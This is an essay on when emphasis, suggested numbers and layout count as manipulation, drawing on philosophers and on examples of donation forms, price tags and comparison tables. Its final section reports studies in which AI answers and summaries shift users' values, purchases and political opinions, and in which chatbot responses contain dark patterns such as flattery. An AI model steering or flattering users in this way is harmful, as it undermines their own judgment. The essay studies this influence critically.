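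Parmer calls this manipulation, and suggests that it uses people's ability to guide themselves to undermine their autonomy in some other respect, though the argument leaves open which. This explains why someone might feel used after making a choice they can fully justify. It also fits fundraising with personalised amounts, which relies on donors' real wish to help. A donor who cares about the cause and trusts the charity has less reason to question the suggested amount than one who cares little.

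### How far the bypass charge fits each case

The charge fits the €50 best when donors cannot see how the charity chose it. A donor who sees a prefilled €50 can easily guess that the charity would like more money, even if she can't tell how much the number influenced her. A personalised list of amounts is a much better example of hidden influence. A donor who leaves the €50 in place because she never looked at it has reflected too little, while one who takes it as advice may have reflected enough. The charity usually cannot tell which donors are which, but it could leave the box empty so that everyone has to choose an amount.

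The crossed-out €80 gives shoppers something to reason about, so the objection that it bypasses reasoning is weak. If the price was genuine, a shopper who treats it as evidence about the coat is using her judgment. The bargain may also attract her more than she realises, in which case part of the influence is hidden. But most shoppers know that shops advertise discounts to sell things. If the shop charged €80 only for a few days, shoppers can reason carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion, and the better complaint is that the shop deceived them.

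The bold battery row comes closest to hidden influence in one respect, because the buyer can see the bold type but not the extra weight it leads her to give battery life. But the row also gives her a relevant fact, and Parmer holds that making a consideration salient is typically not a nudge, since the person then reasons with it. The retailer has influenced what she reasons about, and whether she can fairly complain depends on how much battery life should matter to her.

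## Whether emphasis fits what matters to the choice

The philosopher Robert Noggle has developed a version of the trickery account on which attention, like belief, can be mistaken. Someone's attention is mistaken when they dwell on a fact that has little to do with their decision, or overlook one that has a lot to do with it.

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers inside a person, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to those relevant to their situation. Desires should follow what people think they have most reason to do, and emotions should suit the circumstances. Someone acts manipulatively when they try to move a lever away from its ideal setting.

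Some of Noggle's examples involve no false statement. In one, a man and his partner are deciding whose family to visit over the holidays, and he reminds her that her employer may lay people off, hoping that anxiety will make her give in. The layoffs may be real, but they have no bearing on the holidays. In another, Hansel sulks because he wants Chinese food when it is Gretel's turn to choose the restaurant. She already knows what he wants, so she learns nothing from the sulking. It only gives his preference more weight than it should have under their agreement to take turns. Leaving things out can have a similar effect, as when a charity collects for a good cause without mentioning that much of the money goes to large salaries and other overheads.

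Other examples use similar methods but are not manipulative. Someone may describe starving children in vivid detail so that a listener gives their suffering the weight it deserves. A psychologist may use conditioning to bring a patient's desires into line with the patient's own judgment. Noggle judges influence by the direction in which the influencer means to move the person, not by whether the method is rational. This is his main difference from the bypass account, and it explains why a frightening picture on a cigarette packet need not be manipulative.

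Noggle's *Manipulation, salience, and nudges* applies the idea to choice architecture. He argues that a nudge that changes what stands out is manipulative if it makes a fact more salient than its true relevance and importance warrant, but not if it merely highlights something true and important. He adds that neither kind of nudge seems manipulative on the pressure account.

This standard compares the weight people give an attribute with the weight they should give it. Economists' salience formula predicts how much weight people will give the battery row because of contrast, but not how much they should give it.

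Noggle's book *Manipulation* (2025) widens the account by defining manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. The mistake can be a faulty belief, emotion or pattern of attention, or a choice that goes against the person's own better judgment. This last kind is meant to cover nagging, as when a parent buys a child a phone while still thinking it a bad idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether pressure works this way. Some parents may sensibly decide that ending the nagging is worth the price of a phone.

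### Labels on genetically modified food

Sunstein thinks it is hard to accuse anyone of manipulation just for providing facts. But he says the charge would not be unreasonable if a government made sellers disclose one of a product's many aspects and this fixed people's attention on it. His example is a compulsory label on genetically modified food, which opponents can plausibly say arouses concern without any objective reason. He adds that private companies may do the same by making a real feature of a product look far more important than it is.

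On Noggle's standard, whether a label is manipulative depends on how much genetic modification ought to matter to the shopper. If the approved foods are as safe to eat as any others, it should matter very little to someone who only wants safe food, and a red warning on the front of the packet would give it far too much prominence. But another shopper may want to avoid these foods for religious reasons, or because she dislikes the companies that sell the seeds. She needs the information because she can't identify these foods by sight. A line in the list of ingredients might suit both shoppers, since the second will look for it there and the first probably won't.

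Sunstein also mentions a company that promotes an expensive credit card by emphasising its low introductory rate. Here the right emphasis is easier to work out. Suppose the card charges 2 per cent a year for six months and 25 per cent after that. Ignoring compound interest, someone who borrows €1,000 for two years pays about €10 in interest for the first six months and €375 for the rest. An advertisement with "2%" in huge type draws this borrower's attention to less than 3 per cent of the interest. But the 2 per cent rate is the one that matters to a borrower who repays everything within six months.

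### Applying the standard to the three cases

The standard works well for the laptop table. If one laptop runs for five hours longer than the other and the remaining rows are nearly equal, the bold type directs buyers to the main difference. The same bold type would distract them from a €300 difference in price if the batteries differed by only ten minutes. In most tables no single difference stands out this much, so the right emphasis varies from buyer to buyer.

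A genuine former price of €80 deserves some attention as evidence about the coat. But the shopper is deciding whether to pay €60 for it, and if the tag shows "SAVE €20" in larger type than the price, she may think mostly about money she isn't spending. Whether she is giving the saving too much attention depends on whether enjoying a bargain is a good reason to buy. In the example based on Thaler's model, most of the tag's appeal came from that enjoyment. It would count as a distraction in the standard economic model, though a shopper who hunts for bargains as a hobby could reasonably disagree.

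A donor has reason to think about what a gift will do and what she can afford. The Bavarian State Opera wrote in its letter that €100 would let one child take part, which drew attention to what the gift would do, much like Noggle's famine appeal. A bare €50 on the form draws attention only to what the charity would like. The suggested sum deserves some weight if the charity chose it because of what it needs, and less if the charity chose it because it brings in the most money. Noggle's example of overheads suggests a separate complaint about omission. A charity that prints "€50 buys a school kit" in bold, but omits that most of each gift pays for fundraising, would still mislead donors if it changed the number to €20.

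### When a number deserves no weight

An arbitrary anchor should get no weight, so any influence it has is too much. In one respect, this makes it the clearest case under Noggle's standard. People disagree about how much battery life matters, but they agree that a wheel of fortune has no bearing on how many African countries belong to the United Nations.

Suppose a man selling his flat mentions that the number 450 bus stops outside, only so that buyers will have 450 in mind when they make an offer in thousands of euros. Research on incidental anchors suggests that this would probably fail. He would still be acting manipulatively under Noggle's 1996 definition, which requires only the attempt.

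Most numbers on forms and price tags carry some information, so the weighted average used earlier for the coat can serve as the standard for how much weight to give them. A crossed-out price gets too much weight if it raises the shopper's estimate more than her trust in that price justifies.

However, a number can change an answer without attracting too much attention. A donor who writes €40 instead of €25 because of scale distortion may not be dwelling on anything irrelevant. On Noggle's later account, this can count as a mistake if she would otherwise have thought €25 a decent sum. But if she had only a range of acceptable sums in mind, as Ariely and colleagues suggested their students did, it is hard to say that €40 was the wrong one.

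### Whose view of relevance counts

Reasonable people often disagree about what is relevant to a decision. Noggle recognised this problem in 1996 and chose to judge manipulation by the influencer's own view of what the other person should believe, want and attend to. He had two reasons:

- It makes manipulating parallel to lying. A liar says what he himself believes to be false, even if it turns out to be true.
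- People can avoid manipulating others only if they can tell when they are doing it. A salesman knows whether he thinks battery life is important, but he may not know what the customer thinks.

Claudia Mills gave a similar account in 1995, in which a manipulator presents reasons he knows are bad as if they were good. Noggle objects that this leaves out people like Hansel, who sulks without offering a reason.

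Judging by the influencer's view has some odd results, several of which Noggle accepts. By this standard, an advertiser who believes his advertisement does not manipulate anyone. Neither does a racist who stirs up fears he thinks are justified, although Noggle says this may be worse than manipulation by someone who only pretends to be racist.

Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, tests the view with an egotist called Egon, who thinks other people's ideal state is whatever serves Egon. Even when he deceives people or plays on their feelings to get his way, he doesn't count as manipulating them, because he isn't moving them away from what he considers ideal. If he weakens and gives someone honest help, he does count as manipulating them. Real people are rarely this extreme, but Werner's point is that, on this view, the more self-serving someone's idea of what is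 good for others, the harder it is to accuse them of manipulation.

Jason Hanna argued in 2015 for an objective standard, which would count Egon as a manipulator. This standard works well when the costs are financial, as with the credit card, but less well when people have no agreed way to weigh the considerations, as with the charity's two letters to donors. Werner also finds it strange that, on this standard, one person could manipulate another by moving her towards a view they both sincerely hold after careful thought.

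Judging emphasis by the target's own values seems natural when someone is buying a laptop, since the buyer has to live with it. Sunstein comes close to this when he says a manipulator keeps people from assessing costs and benefits "on the chooser's own terms". But an influencer often can't know what those terms are, and some people's values are themselves a problem. A donor with an irrational sense of guilt may think that every appeal deserves all her savings, and a charity that played on her guilt would then be giving her the emphasis she thinks right.

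### Two buyers and one highlight

Suppose Ruth and Daniel are each choosing between the same two cars, both of which meet the legal safety standards. Their incomes and driving habits are the same, but they have different priorities. After thinking it over, Ruth would want safety to make up 70 per cent of her decision and price 30 per cent. Daniel would weigh them equally, because he would rather spend the difference on music lessons for his daughter. The cars score as follows out of 10:

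| Car | Safety | Low price | Total if safety counts for 50% | Total if safety counts for 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer car | 9 | 4 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| Cheaper car | 6 | 8 | 7.0 | 6.6 |

On the dealer's ordinary list, the price stands out, and both buyers give safety a weight of 50 per cent. Both choose the cheaper car, which is right for Daniel but leaves Ruth 0.9 points worse off by her own standard. The dealer then prints the safety ratings in bold, which raises the weight to 70 per cent for both. They now choose the safer car, which is right for Ruth but leaves Daniel 0.5 points worse off by his own standard.

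If the buyer's own values set the standard, the bold type corrects Ruth's attention and distorts Daniel's. If the dealer's view sets it, a dealer who believes that everyone should give safety 70 per cent of the weight manipulates neither buyer. By the same standard, a dealer who thinks 50 per cent is right, but uses the bold type to sell the more expensive car, acts manipulatively towards both, even though Ruth gets the car she ought to have.

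An objective standard does not properly account for Daniel's priorities. If 70 per cent is the correct weight for everyone, the bold type improved his decision, whatever he says. If any weight between 40 and 80 per cent is reasonable, neither list misled anyone, and he has no grounds to complain about ending up with a car that suits him less well.

Werner reports that Noggle, in *Manipulation, salience, and nudges*, suggested using the influencer's view to judge a person's conduct and objective criteria to decide public policy, such as whether health workers should use nudges. Werner replies that this gives "manipulative" two meanings with no systematic link.

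It would be better to separate whether the emphasis misled someone from whether anyone is to blame for it. Buyers' own considered priorities would determine whether it misled them, except where something like irrational guilt has distorted those priorities. The dealer would be to blame if he knew the bold type would mislead buyers like Daniel, or didn't bother to find out. This gives the link Werner asks for, because blame depends on the dealer's attitude to the same priorities that determine whether he misled anyone. It also fits the Australian court's ruling on Coles.

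### Carelessness and interference with reasons

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, characterizes manipulators mainly by their indifference to whether their method reveals reasons to the people they influence. The charity's web designer fits this description when she tries three suggested amounts and keeps the one that raises the most. She has no view about what donors ought to attend to, so she isn't trying to lead them away from it and would not count as a manipulator on Noggle's 1996 account. She would on Klenk's, because she never asked whether the number gave anyone a reason to give that amount.

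The difficulty is that people are careless in this way all the time. A job applicant in a good suit has probably never asked whether the suit is a reason to hire him. It would help to consider how much is at stake and how easily the influencer could have checked. A charity that already tests which suggested amount raises the most money could also ask a few hundred donors how they understood the suggestion.

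On Massimo Renzo's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls especially sophisticated, a manipulator intentionally, not just carelessly, interferes with people's efforts to respond to their reasons. As a result, they either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. The manipulator uses their ability to reason and act rather than bypassing it. The grocer in Parmer's example, who relies on customers to take the first acceptable snack, would probably count as a manipulator.

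The part about wrong reasons matters because emphasis can lead someone to a good choice for a bad reason. Suppose the dealer gets Ruth to buy the safer car by dwelling on its leather seats. She has the right car and doesn't regret it, but the dealer has still steered her with something she thinks should hardly count. A test that looked only at whether buyers were satisfied afterwards would miss this. Renzo's definition doesn't settle which reasons count, however. The encyclopedia notes that reasons can be objective or subjective, moral or prudential, and that the approach is hard to evaluate until someone chooses among them.

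### Manipulation as a matter of degree

Shlomo Cohen argues in his 2025 book that no definition will separate manipulation from other influence. According to the encyclopedia, he treats manipulation as a cluster of features, and an influence can have more or fewer of them, each to a greater or lesser degree. The features include exploiting psychological weaknesses, lacking transparency, having effects that the target doesn't want, and departing from what people would expect in the situation. The metaphor of operating a person like a machine ties them together.

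By these criteria, a personalised list of donation amounts is more manipulative than a bold row. Donors can't see how the charity calculated the list, and few would expect their browsing history to affect it. Shoppers can see bold type and expect retailers to emphasise things.

Cohen's approach also avoids an awkward result of the proportionality standard. Hardly any layout gives every attribute exactly the weight it deserves, so on a strict reading almost every layout misplaces some emphasis. Noggle can reply that only intentional distortion counts as manipulation. Even then, a retailer who deliberately makes battery life seem slightly more important than it is would count as manipulative, just like one who emphasizes it to hide a €300 price difference.

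The drawback of Cohen's approach is that we can infer less about whether something is wrong from the fact that it is manipulative. He denies that manipulation is even typically bad, because people constantly use mild forms of it to put each other at ease. Someone who accepted this could agree that the bold row is a little manipulative and still see no reason for the retailer to remove it. Noggle and Cohen defended their positions against each other in a 2026 debate in the Journal of Practical Ethics.

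### Whether buyers are right to follow what stands out

Watzl argues in *The Rationality of Salience*, a draft paper, that people are rationally entitled to attend to what stands out to them, unless they have reasons not to or something is distorting their attention. He compares this to sight, where people may generally believe what they seem to see without first checking that their eyes work, although optical illusions sometimes fool them. His argument gives grounds for rejecting a defence that a retailer might offer, that buyers are responsible for their own attention and a sensible person would not let bold type guide it.

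Watzl gives three arguments for this entitlement. People have to rely on salience to act at all, so rationality can't require them to do without it. They also experience salience as a demand from their situation, and implicitly accept its authority. And the system that produces salience functions to direct attention to whatever most needs it.

The entitlement covers only attention, and Watzl says explicitly that it doesn't make preferring the most salient option rational. A buyer can therefore reasonably read the bold battery row first, and the retailer can't fairly blame her for that, but she makes a mistake if she gives battery life more weight because the row is bold.

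In Watzl's view, the entitlement weakens as people acquire reasons to distrust what stands out. A buyer has such a reason if she knows that the retailer highlights its most profitable laptops, but she may not be able to act on it fully. Watzl notes that people can't change at will how salient a pop-up window is to them. The same is presumably true of a row in bold type, so the battery row will still catch her eye even if she reminds herself to read the others.

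## What follows from the fact that some presentation is unavoidable

A retailer accused of steering buyers with the battery row has an obvious reply: some row will always catch the eye first, so why not that one? Nudging has a well-known defence of the same kind. Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, imagine the director of a company cafeteria who discovers that the order of the food affects what people eat. She can choose the order she thinks best for her customers, choose at random, or try to make them as fat as possible. Thaler and Sunstein ask whether anyone would recommend either of the last two. Spelled out, the defence goes like this:

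1. Somebody has to put the food in some order.
2. Every order affects what people choose.
3. So whoever sets the order influences people, whatever they do.
4. So choosing an order for its effects is not objectionable in itself.

People can still object to a particular effect. The Living Library's *Nudging and Choice Architecture* reproduces an abstract in which Sunstein says it is reasonable to oppose particular nudges but pointless to oppose nudging in general, since even the weather nudges people.

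The argument is strongest for pensions. Madrian and Shea found that initial enrolment in a company savings plan rose from 49 to 86 per cent when new employees had to opt out instead of opting in. An employer has to decide what happens to people who don't return the form, and Thaler and Sunstein point out that no law of nature sets their contribution at zero.

### Three claims in one

The fact that some presentation is unavoidable doesn't show that this particular one is, or that choosing it for its effect is innocent. Any table has a top row, but the battery row doesn't have to be at the top, and no row has to be bold. Even if the retailer had to emphasise something, its reason for picking the battery could still be a bad one.

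Thaler and Sunstein blur these claims when they say that paternalism is often unavoidable. They call a policy paternalistic if someone selects it to make people better off by influencing their choices. A cafeteria director who arranges the food to save time restocking doesn't have that purpose, even though she can't avoid affecting what people eat. Ivanković and Moles draw the same distinction in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view* (2025), and add that critics of nudging have never denied that surroundings influence people.

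### The crowded subway car

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers the argument with a story about Jones, who is riding the subway to a job interview. The car is so crowded that he is bound to bump into people, including a rival for the same job. Jones deliberately bumps the rival out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse Jones for doing this.

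The encyclopedia credits Thomas Douglas and Massimo Renzo with similar arguments. Douglas, in *The Mere Substitution Defence of Nudging Works for Neurointerventions Too*, considers the claim that a nudge wrongs nobody if it only replaces one influence with another of the same kind. He imagines a cafeteria that sprays a safe drug into the air to give customers a mild desire for the flavours of vegetables. Chemistry already affects what people want to eat and drink, since low blood sugar makes them hungry and salty food makes them thirsty. The staff have therefore only replaced some chemical influences with others. If such a replacement justifies putting vegetables at eye level, it should also justify the spray, which most people would think wrong.

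One could reply that the spray, unlike the shelf, interferes with people's bodies. Douglas answers that people usually base the right to control one's body on a deeper right to run one's own life, and critics think nudges infringe that deeper right too. He accepts that someone may still find a relevant difference.

These cases show that similar influences in the background do not excuse a deliberate one. They don't show that the bold row is wrong, because a laptop buyer can still read the other three rows, whereas Jones's rival can't get back on the train. The retailer still has to defend the bold type on its merits.

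Blumenthal-Barby argues that it matters whether an influence is deliberate. A patient may know little about the risks of an operation because it is new, or because her doctor withheld them to get her consent. She is equally ignorant either way, but if the doctor withheld the risks, he has imposed his will on her, and she is more likely to reject the decision as not her own. Pedersen's *In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices* (2022) defends intentional influence but describes the critics' complaint in similar terms, as one person substituting their judgment for another's.

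### Knowing the effects and ignoring them

Jones could have kept still and pushed nobody out. Suppose instead that wherever he stood, he would force one passenger off the train, and he knew which passenger it would be in each case. Staying put would then determine who missed the train just as surely as moving would.

The best answer to the subway case relies on situations like this. Ivanković and Moles describe a cafeteria manager, Carolyn, who can predict fairly well what her customers as a group will choose under any layout, including the one she inherited. When a customer complains that she is steering him, she replies that whatever she did, she would have known roughly how the layout would steer customers. They contrast her with Naïve Bill, who has learned one trick and wants to try it out. Bill could have avoided knowingly steering people, so the complaint is valid against him.

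In the next part of the story, Carolyn loses her job because of protests, and untrained staff arrive at almost the same layout by chance. Her successor, James, knows as much as she did and happily leaves it in place. The customers are under the same influence as before. It is hard to see why James should escape a complaint that applied to Carolyn just because he did nothing.

This seems right about responsibility. If a retailer has tested its table and knows that putting the row in bold sells more of the longer-lasting laptop, it can't call the plain table neutral just because the table is plain or because it chose to ignore the test result.

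But Ivanković and Moles also conclude that when effects are this predictable, it makes little moral difference whether the manager intends them or merely foresees them. They cite experiments by Joshua Knobe in which people often judged a foreseen harm as if it were intended, though they concede that people don't usually treat foreseen benefits that way. The conclusion seems too strong, because someone can know what each layout does without choosing a layout for that reason. The retailer could order the rows by how often buyers ask about them, knowing that the top row will get extra weight. Most buyers would accept that reason, but few would accept putting the battery row first because it sells the laptop with the higher profit margin.

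Ivanković and Moles say that their argument is neutral about which way to steer people, and that customers may still object to what a layout promotes. So a retailer can't use the argument to defend a layout that promotes a bad purchase.

### Avoidable numbers and unavoidable order

The appeal to unavoidability is much weaker for suggested numbers than for the order of a list.

| Presentation | What the designer could leave out | What has to remain |
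|---|---|---|
| Donation form | The €50 | A way to enter an amount |
| Price tag | The crossed-out €80 | The €60 selling price |
| Laptop table | The bold type | Some choice of rows, in some order |
| Short summary of the laptops | Any single fact | Some choice of facts, in some order |

The shop can't blame European law for the old price either, because it doesn't have to announce a reduction.

A table with four rows has 24 possible orders, and each puts some attribute at the top. Someone who summarizes twelve facts by picking three can choose 220 different sets and put each set in six orders, which makes 1,320 possible summaries. Every one of them emphasizes some facts over others, so the writer can only have better or worse reasons for choosing one.

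Leaving out a suggested amount does not remove all influence. A donor filling in a blank amount may start from her last gift or the price of lunch. But the charity hasn't supplied that number, so it can no longer profit from donors who mistake the amount it wants for the amount people usually give.

### What the remedies cost

An empty field on a donation form makes people choose an amount for themselves. Thaler and Sunstein discuss a similar approach to pensions, in which an employer requires everyone to say yes or no to enrolling. They cite a study by Choi and colleagues in which this produced more enrolment than an opt-in plan but less than automatic enrolment, so some employees who would have benefited from a default may lose out. They also note that many people would rather not have to choose, which makes the requirement slightly paternalistic. These drawbacks are smaller on a donation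 form, because donors already came to make a decision. On betterplace.org, a prefilled €50 also raised no detectably larger total than a zero. But more graduates pledged money by phone when the caller named $20, so an empty field may still put off people who want to know what is normal.

Random order removes the suspicion that somebody chose the order for its effect, but it doesn't remove the effect. On a ballot, for example, the first name gets a few extra votes. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 voters pick whoever comes first, and the rest prefer Smith to Jones by 49,800 to 49,200. If officials draw lots once and use the same order on every ballot, Jones has an even chance of coming first and winning by 50,200 to 49,800. If they print half the ballots each way, Smith wins by 50,300 to 49,700. Rotating the names keeps the order from deciding the winner, though each voter still sees one name first.

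Rotating the rows of the laptop table would likewise even out the effect across buyers without giving any of them a neutral table. It would also lose a useful order and annoy people who came back to check something. Ivanković and Moles point to a more serious problem with randomising. A cafeteria that randomised its layout could give the best spot to iron-enriched food, which would help most customers but could badly harm people with haemochromatosis, a condition in which iron builds up in the organs. If the manager rules out such layouts beforehand, she is again making design choices. Ivanković and Moles also doubt that a doctor could randomise the framing of a diagnosis, though tossing a coin between "90 per cent survive" and "10 per cent die" seems possible, if odd.

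The doctor could more sensibly give both figures, though one still has to come first. The order presumably matters less than omitting one would, but giving both takes longer, and a leaflet covering ten risks would need twenty figures. Some presentations, such as a €50 suggestion, also have no natural counterpart to print beside them.

Another option is to ask people for the reasons behind their choice, which the legal scholar Gregory Mitchell says can reduce framing effects. Ivanković and Moles reply with the example of Jeff, a student whose cafeteria puts up posters about how layouts influence people and has its staff prompt him to think. He does so for a few days, until he is busy with exams and stops noticing. People can't reflect carefully on every shelf and form. In *Transparency and nudging*, a review of the experiments, Michaelsen (2024) found that telling people about a nudge doesn't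 generally weaken it either. Disclosure is therefore more useful for keeping designers honest than for cancelling the nudge's effect.

If a charity wants to show a number, it could show a range and say where it comes from. On betterplace.org, the form could have said that about half of earlier gifts were between €10 and €50. Donors would then know what the numbers meant, and journalists could check them. But the numbers would still be anchors, and might make a €5 gift look stingy and a €100 gift look excessive. The charity would also have to choose an honest statistic. The average gift from visitors who saw a zero was just over €50, while the median gift on the platform was €20, so "Average gift: €50" would have been true but would have misled most donors.

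A comparison website could let buyers set the weights themselves. This would help Ruth and Daniel, who disagreed about how much safety should count when choosing a car. However, the controls need starting values, and many people have no exact weights in mind. The website also still decides which attributes to offer and how to turn euros and hours into scores.

Suppose one laptop costs €800 and runs for 10 hours, and another costs €1,000 and runs for 15. A buyer tells a comparison website that price and battery life matter equally. If the website gives 10 points to whichever laptop is better on each attribute and 0 to the other, they tie at an average of 5. It could instead score them against the whole market, giving one point for every €200 below €2,300 and one for every hour above five. The cheaper laptop then gets 7.5 for price and 5 for battery life, an average of 6.25, while the more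 expensive one gets 6.5 and 10, an average of 8.25. The designer's choice of scale therefore determines whether the laptops tie or the more expensive one wins, even though the buyer set the weights.

### One test for governments and firms

A health ministry and a supermarket can both put a product at eye level to sell more of it. Mark White, a critic of government nudging, thinks this is worse when the ministry does it. He argues that customers can go to another shop, that businesses don't claim to know what is good for their customers, and that people expect businesses to manipulate them but expect better of their government.

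Two political theorists who write about manipulation in public policy reject this double standard. On their account, influencers do not manipulate if they offer reasons they find suitable themselves and are honest about the relevant facts and their own intentions. An unexplained layout offers no evident reasons, so they count it as at least mildly manipulative. To judge how manipulative it is, they imagine the influencer putting up an honest notice, and the more embarrassing the notice would be, the more manipulative they consider the layout. The ministry's notice would say that fruit is at eye level because people are more likely to take it there and the ministry wants them to eat well. The supermarket's might say that the best shelf went to the brand that paid most for it.

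By this test, a charity could admit with little embarrassment that it shows everyone €50 because that raises the most money. It would be more awkward to tell a donor that her list starts at €150 because a model has estimated the most she can be persuaded to give.

The theorists also reply to White that customers can leave only if they notice the influence and can find a shop that doesn't use it. They add that it is unclear why steering people for profit should be better than steering them for their own good, and that people's skill at resisting manipulation doesn't change what the manipulator is trying to do.

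Blumenthal-Barby gives more weight to expectations. She thinks most people would not object to a shopkeeper whose display draws attention to the expensive goods, but might object to a government that pumped the smell of fruit through public transport to improve passengers' diets.

These views are compatible if everyone applies the same test and counts people's expectations among the facts. A shopper who knows that shops promote expensive goods can allow for this, so the shopkeeper hides less. But a shopper who expects advertising may not know that brands pay for shelf space. A government may also bear more responsibility because people can't easily go elsewhere.

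The theorists add that a nudge should count as problematically manipulative only if it is more manipulative than the most likely alternative. This test could be too lenient, since a charity can usually find a pushier charity to compare itself with. The comparison is more useful when the alternative is something the same designer could easily have done. The charity could easily have left the box empty, so it needs a good reason to show €50. The retailer could just as easily drop the bold type, but if it moved the battery row from the top of the table, another row would take its place.

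## Emphasis and suggested numbers in AI answers

An answer from an AI system such as ChatGPT, like the short summary of the laptops, can't avoid emphasising something. The emphasis can come from which facts the answer mentions, which it puts first, how much space it gives each, which claims it qualifies, and which number it gives first.

A large language model generates these answers. It is a program that has learned to produce text from a vast amount of existing writing and, usually, from people's ratings of its earlier answers. When a shop prints a row in bold, somebody at the shop chose to do it, but an AI answer may open with a drug's side effects without anyone having chosen to put them first.

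### Two answers from the same five facts

Suppose a doctor offers a woman an imaginary pill to prevent heart attacks. She asks an AI system about it, and the relevant facts are these:

1. Over ten years, 10 in 100 people like her have a heart attack without the pill, and 7 in 100 have one with it.
2. She would take one pill a day.
3. About 5 in 100 people get muscle pain, which goes away when they stop.
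4. She would need a blood test every year.
5. She can stop at any time.

The system could answer:

> This pill prevents heart attacks. It cuts your risk over the next ten years by 30 per cent, from 10 in 100 to 7 in 100. It is just one pill a day, and you can stop at any time. You would have a blood test once a year. A few people (about 5 in 100) get muscle pain, but it goes away when they stop.

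Or it could answer:

> Over the next ten years, 90 in 100 people like you will not have a heart attack even without this pill. With it, that rises to 93. You would have to take it every day and have a blood test every year. About 5 in 100 people get muscle pain, and they have to stop taking the pill to get rid of it. You can stop at any time.

Both answers contain all five facts and nothing false. Most readers would probably read the first as advice to take the pill and the second as advice not to. The first opens with "30 per cent" and plays down the muscle pain with "a few" and "but". The second opens with 90 people who don't need the pill and describes the daily routine as something she would "have to" do.

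Neither answer includes a question about how much she would mind taking pills and having blood tests for ten years, though her decision may depend on it. Suppose she thinks a heart attack is as bad as 20 spells of muscle pain. For every 100 people who take the pill, 3 avoid a heart attack and 5 get muscle pain, so the net benefit is equivalent to avoiding 3 × 20 − 5 = 55 spells of muscle pain. But all 100 have to follow the routine, so the pill is worth taking only if she minds the routine less than 0.55 times as much as a spell of muscle pain. A good answer would include this question early on, but the system can only work out that the routine matters to her decision if it knows how she feels about the other outcomes.

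### Answers without a recommendation

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested whether an AI system can avoid steering people by helping them think and leaving the decision to them. In each of three rounds, 200 American adults read a real dilemma from the internet, wrote advice for the person facing it, and answered a questionnaire about their own values. One dilemma was whether to take a better-paid job in another city when the person's partner liked their current city.

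In the second round, 150 participants discussed the dilemma with OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini before writing. The researchers had instructed all three models to help people reason but never to recommend an action or argue for particular values. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written text that restated considerations already in the dilemma.

The researchers then calculated how much each person valued things such as achievement and independence relative to things such as tradition and care for others. Compared with reading the text, conversation moved this score towards personal interests by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. These effects are medium-sized (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). By the third round, which involved no AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

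A short-lived shift can still matter if someone makes a decision while it lasts. But the study doesn't show that the models' emphasis caused the shift. People who had a conversation had to put their thoughts into words, and they spent nearly four minutes longer on the task than people who read the text. The researchers did not score which option people recommended, so the shift may not have changed anyone's advice.

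Participants' opinions of the models did not predict how far their values moved, so liking or trusting a system seems to be a poor guide to its influence. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied more directly what people notice by showing 34 people eleven scenarios. Each scenario paired a neutral AI response with one containing a "dark pattern", a term for manipulative design first used for websites and apps. Participants often spotted biased framing, a commercial agenda or an overconfident tone. They were more likely to miss or excuse flattery, politeness and long-windedness, which look like normal chatbot behaviour. Some preferred the manipulative response because they found it comforting or convenient.

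These participants saw a neutral response beside the manipulative one, but users hardly ever get that comparison. For example, a woman who gets the first answer about the pill doesn't see the second.

### Summaries that change the emphasis

Emphasis is easier to measure when a model summarises a text, because researchers can compare the summary with the original. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) compared summaries of product reviews and news interviews with the originals. The summaries changed the overall tone in 26.4 per cent of cases, for example from positive to neutral, and favoured the earlier part of the text in 10.1 per cent.

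The same project tested whether such changes affect people's willingness to buy. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews or AI summaries of them. They said they would buy the product in 84 per cent of cases after reading a summary and 52 per cent after reading an original.

This gap is weak evidence about ordinary summaries, because the researchers chose extreme changes, such as from negative to positive. Such changes were rare in an earlier version of the study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), where no more than 2.2 per cent of each model's product summaries turned a negative review into a positive one. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would presumably make people less keen to buy. The models were also small or several years old.

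An accurate summary can shift political opinions too. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, had 1,912 Americans read about a general strike in Seattle in 1919 and student protests in 1968. Some read Wikipedia's summaries, and others read factually accurate ones by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The researchers scored readers' opinions on related issues from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal):

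| Summary | Average opinion afterwards |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, no political instruction | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, instructed to take a liberal view | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o, instructed to take a conservative view | 3.36 |

The summaries GPT-4o wrote without any political instruction moved readers about half as far in the liberal direction as its deliberately liberal ones. The shift was small, at 0.14 standard deviations, and the experiment covered only two events. It also compared GPT-4o with Wikipedia, so we can't tell from it which of them gave the events the right emphasis.

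*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* helps separate the effect of what a summary emphasises from the effect of where it appears. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results on debated health topics. Summaries that stressed benefits or harms moved attitudes about a quarter of a standard deviation in the expected direction, compared with pages that had no summary. Moving a summary from the middle of the page to the top increased this effect by 0.17 standard deviations for summaries that stressed harms and by 0.10 for those that stressed benefits, though the second increase could be due to chance. Position had no detectable effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

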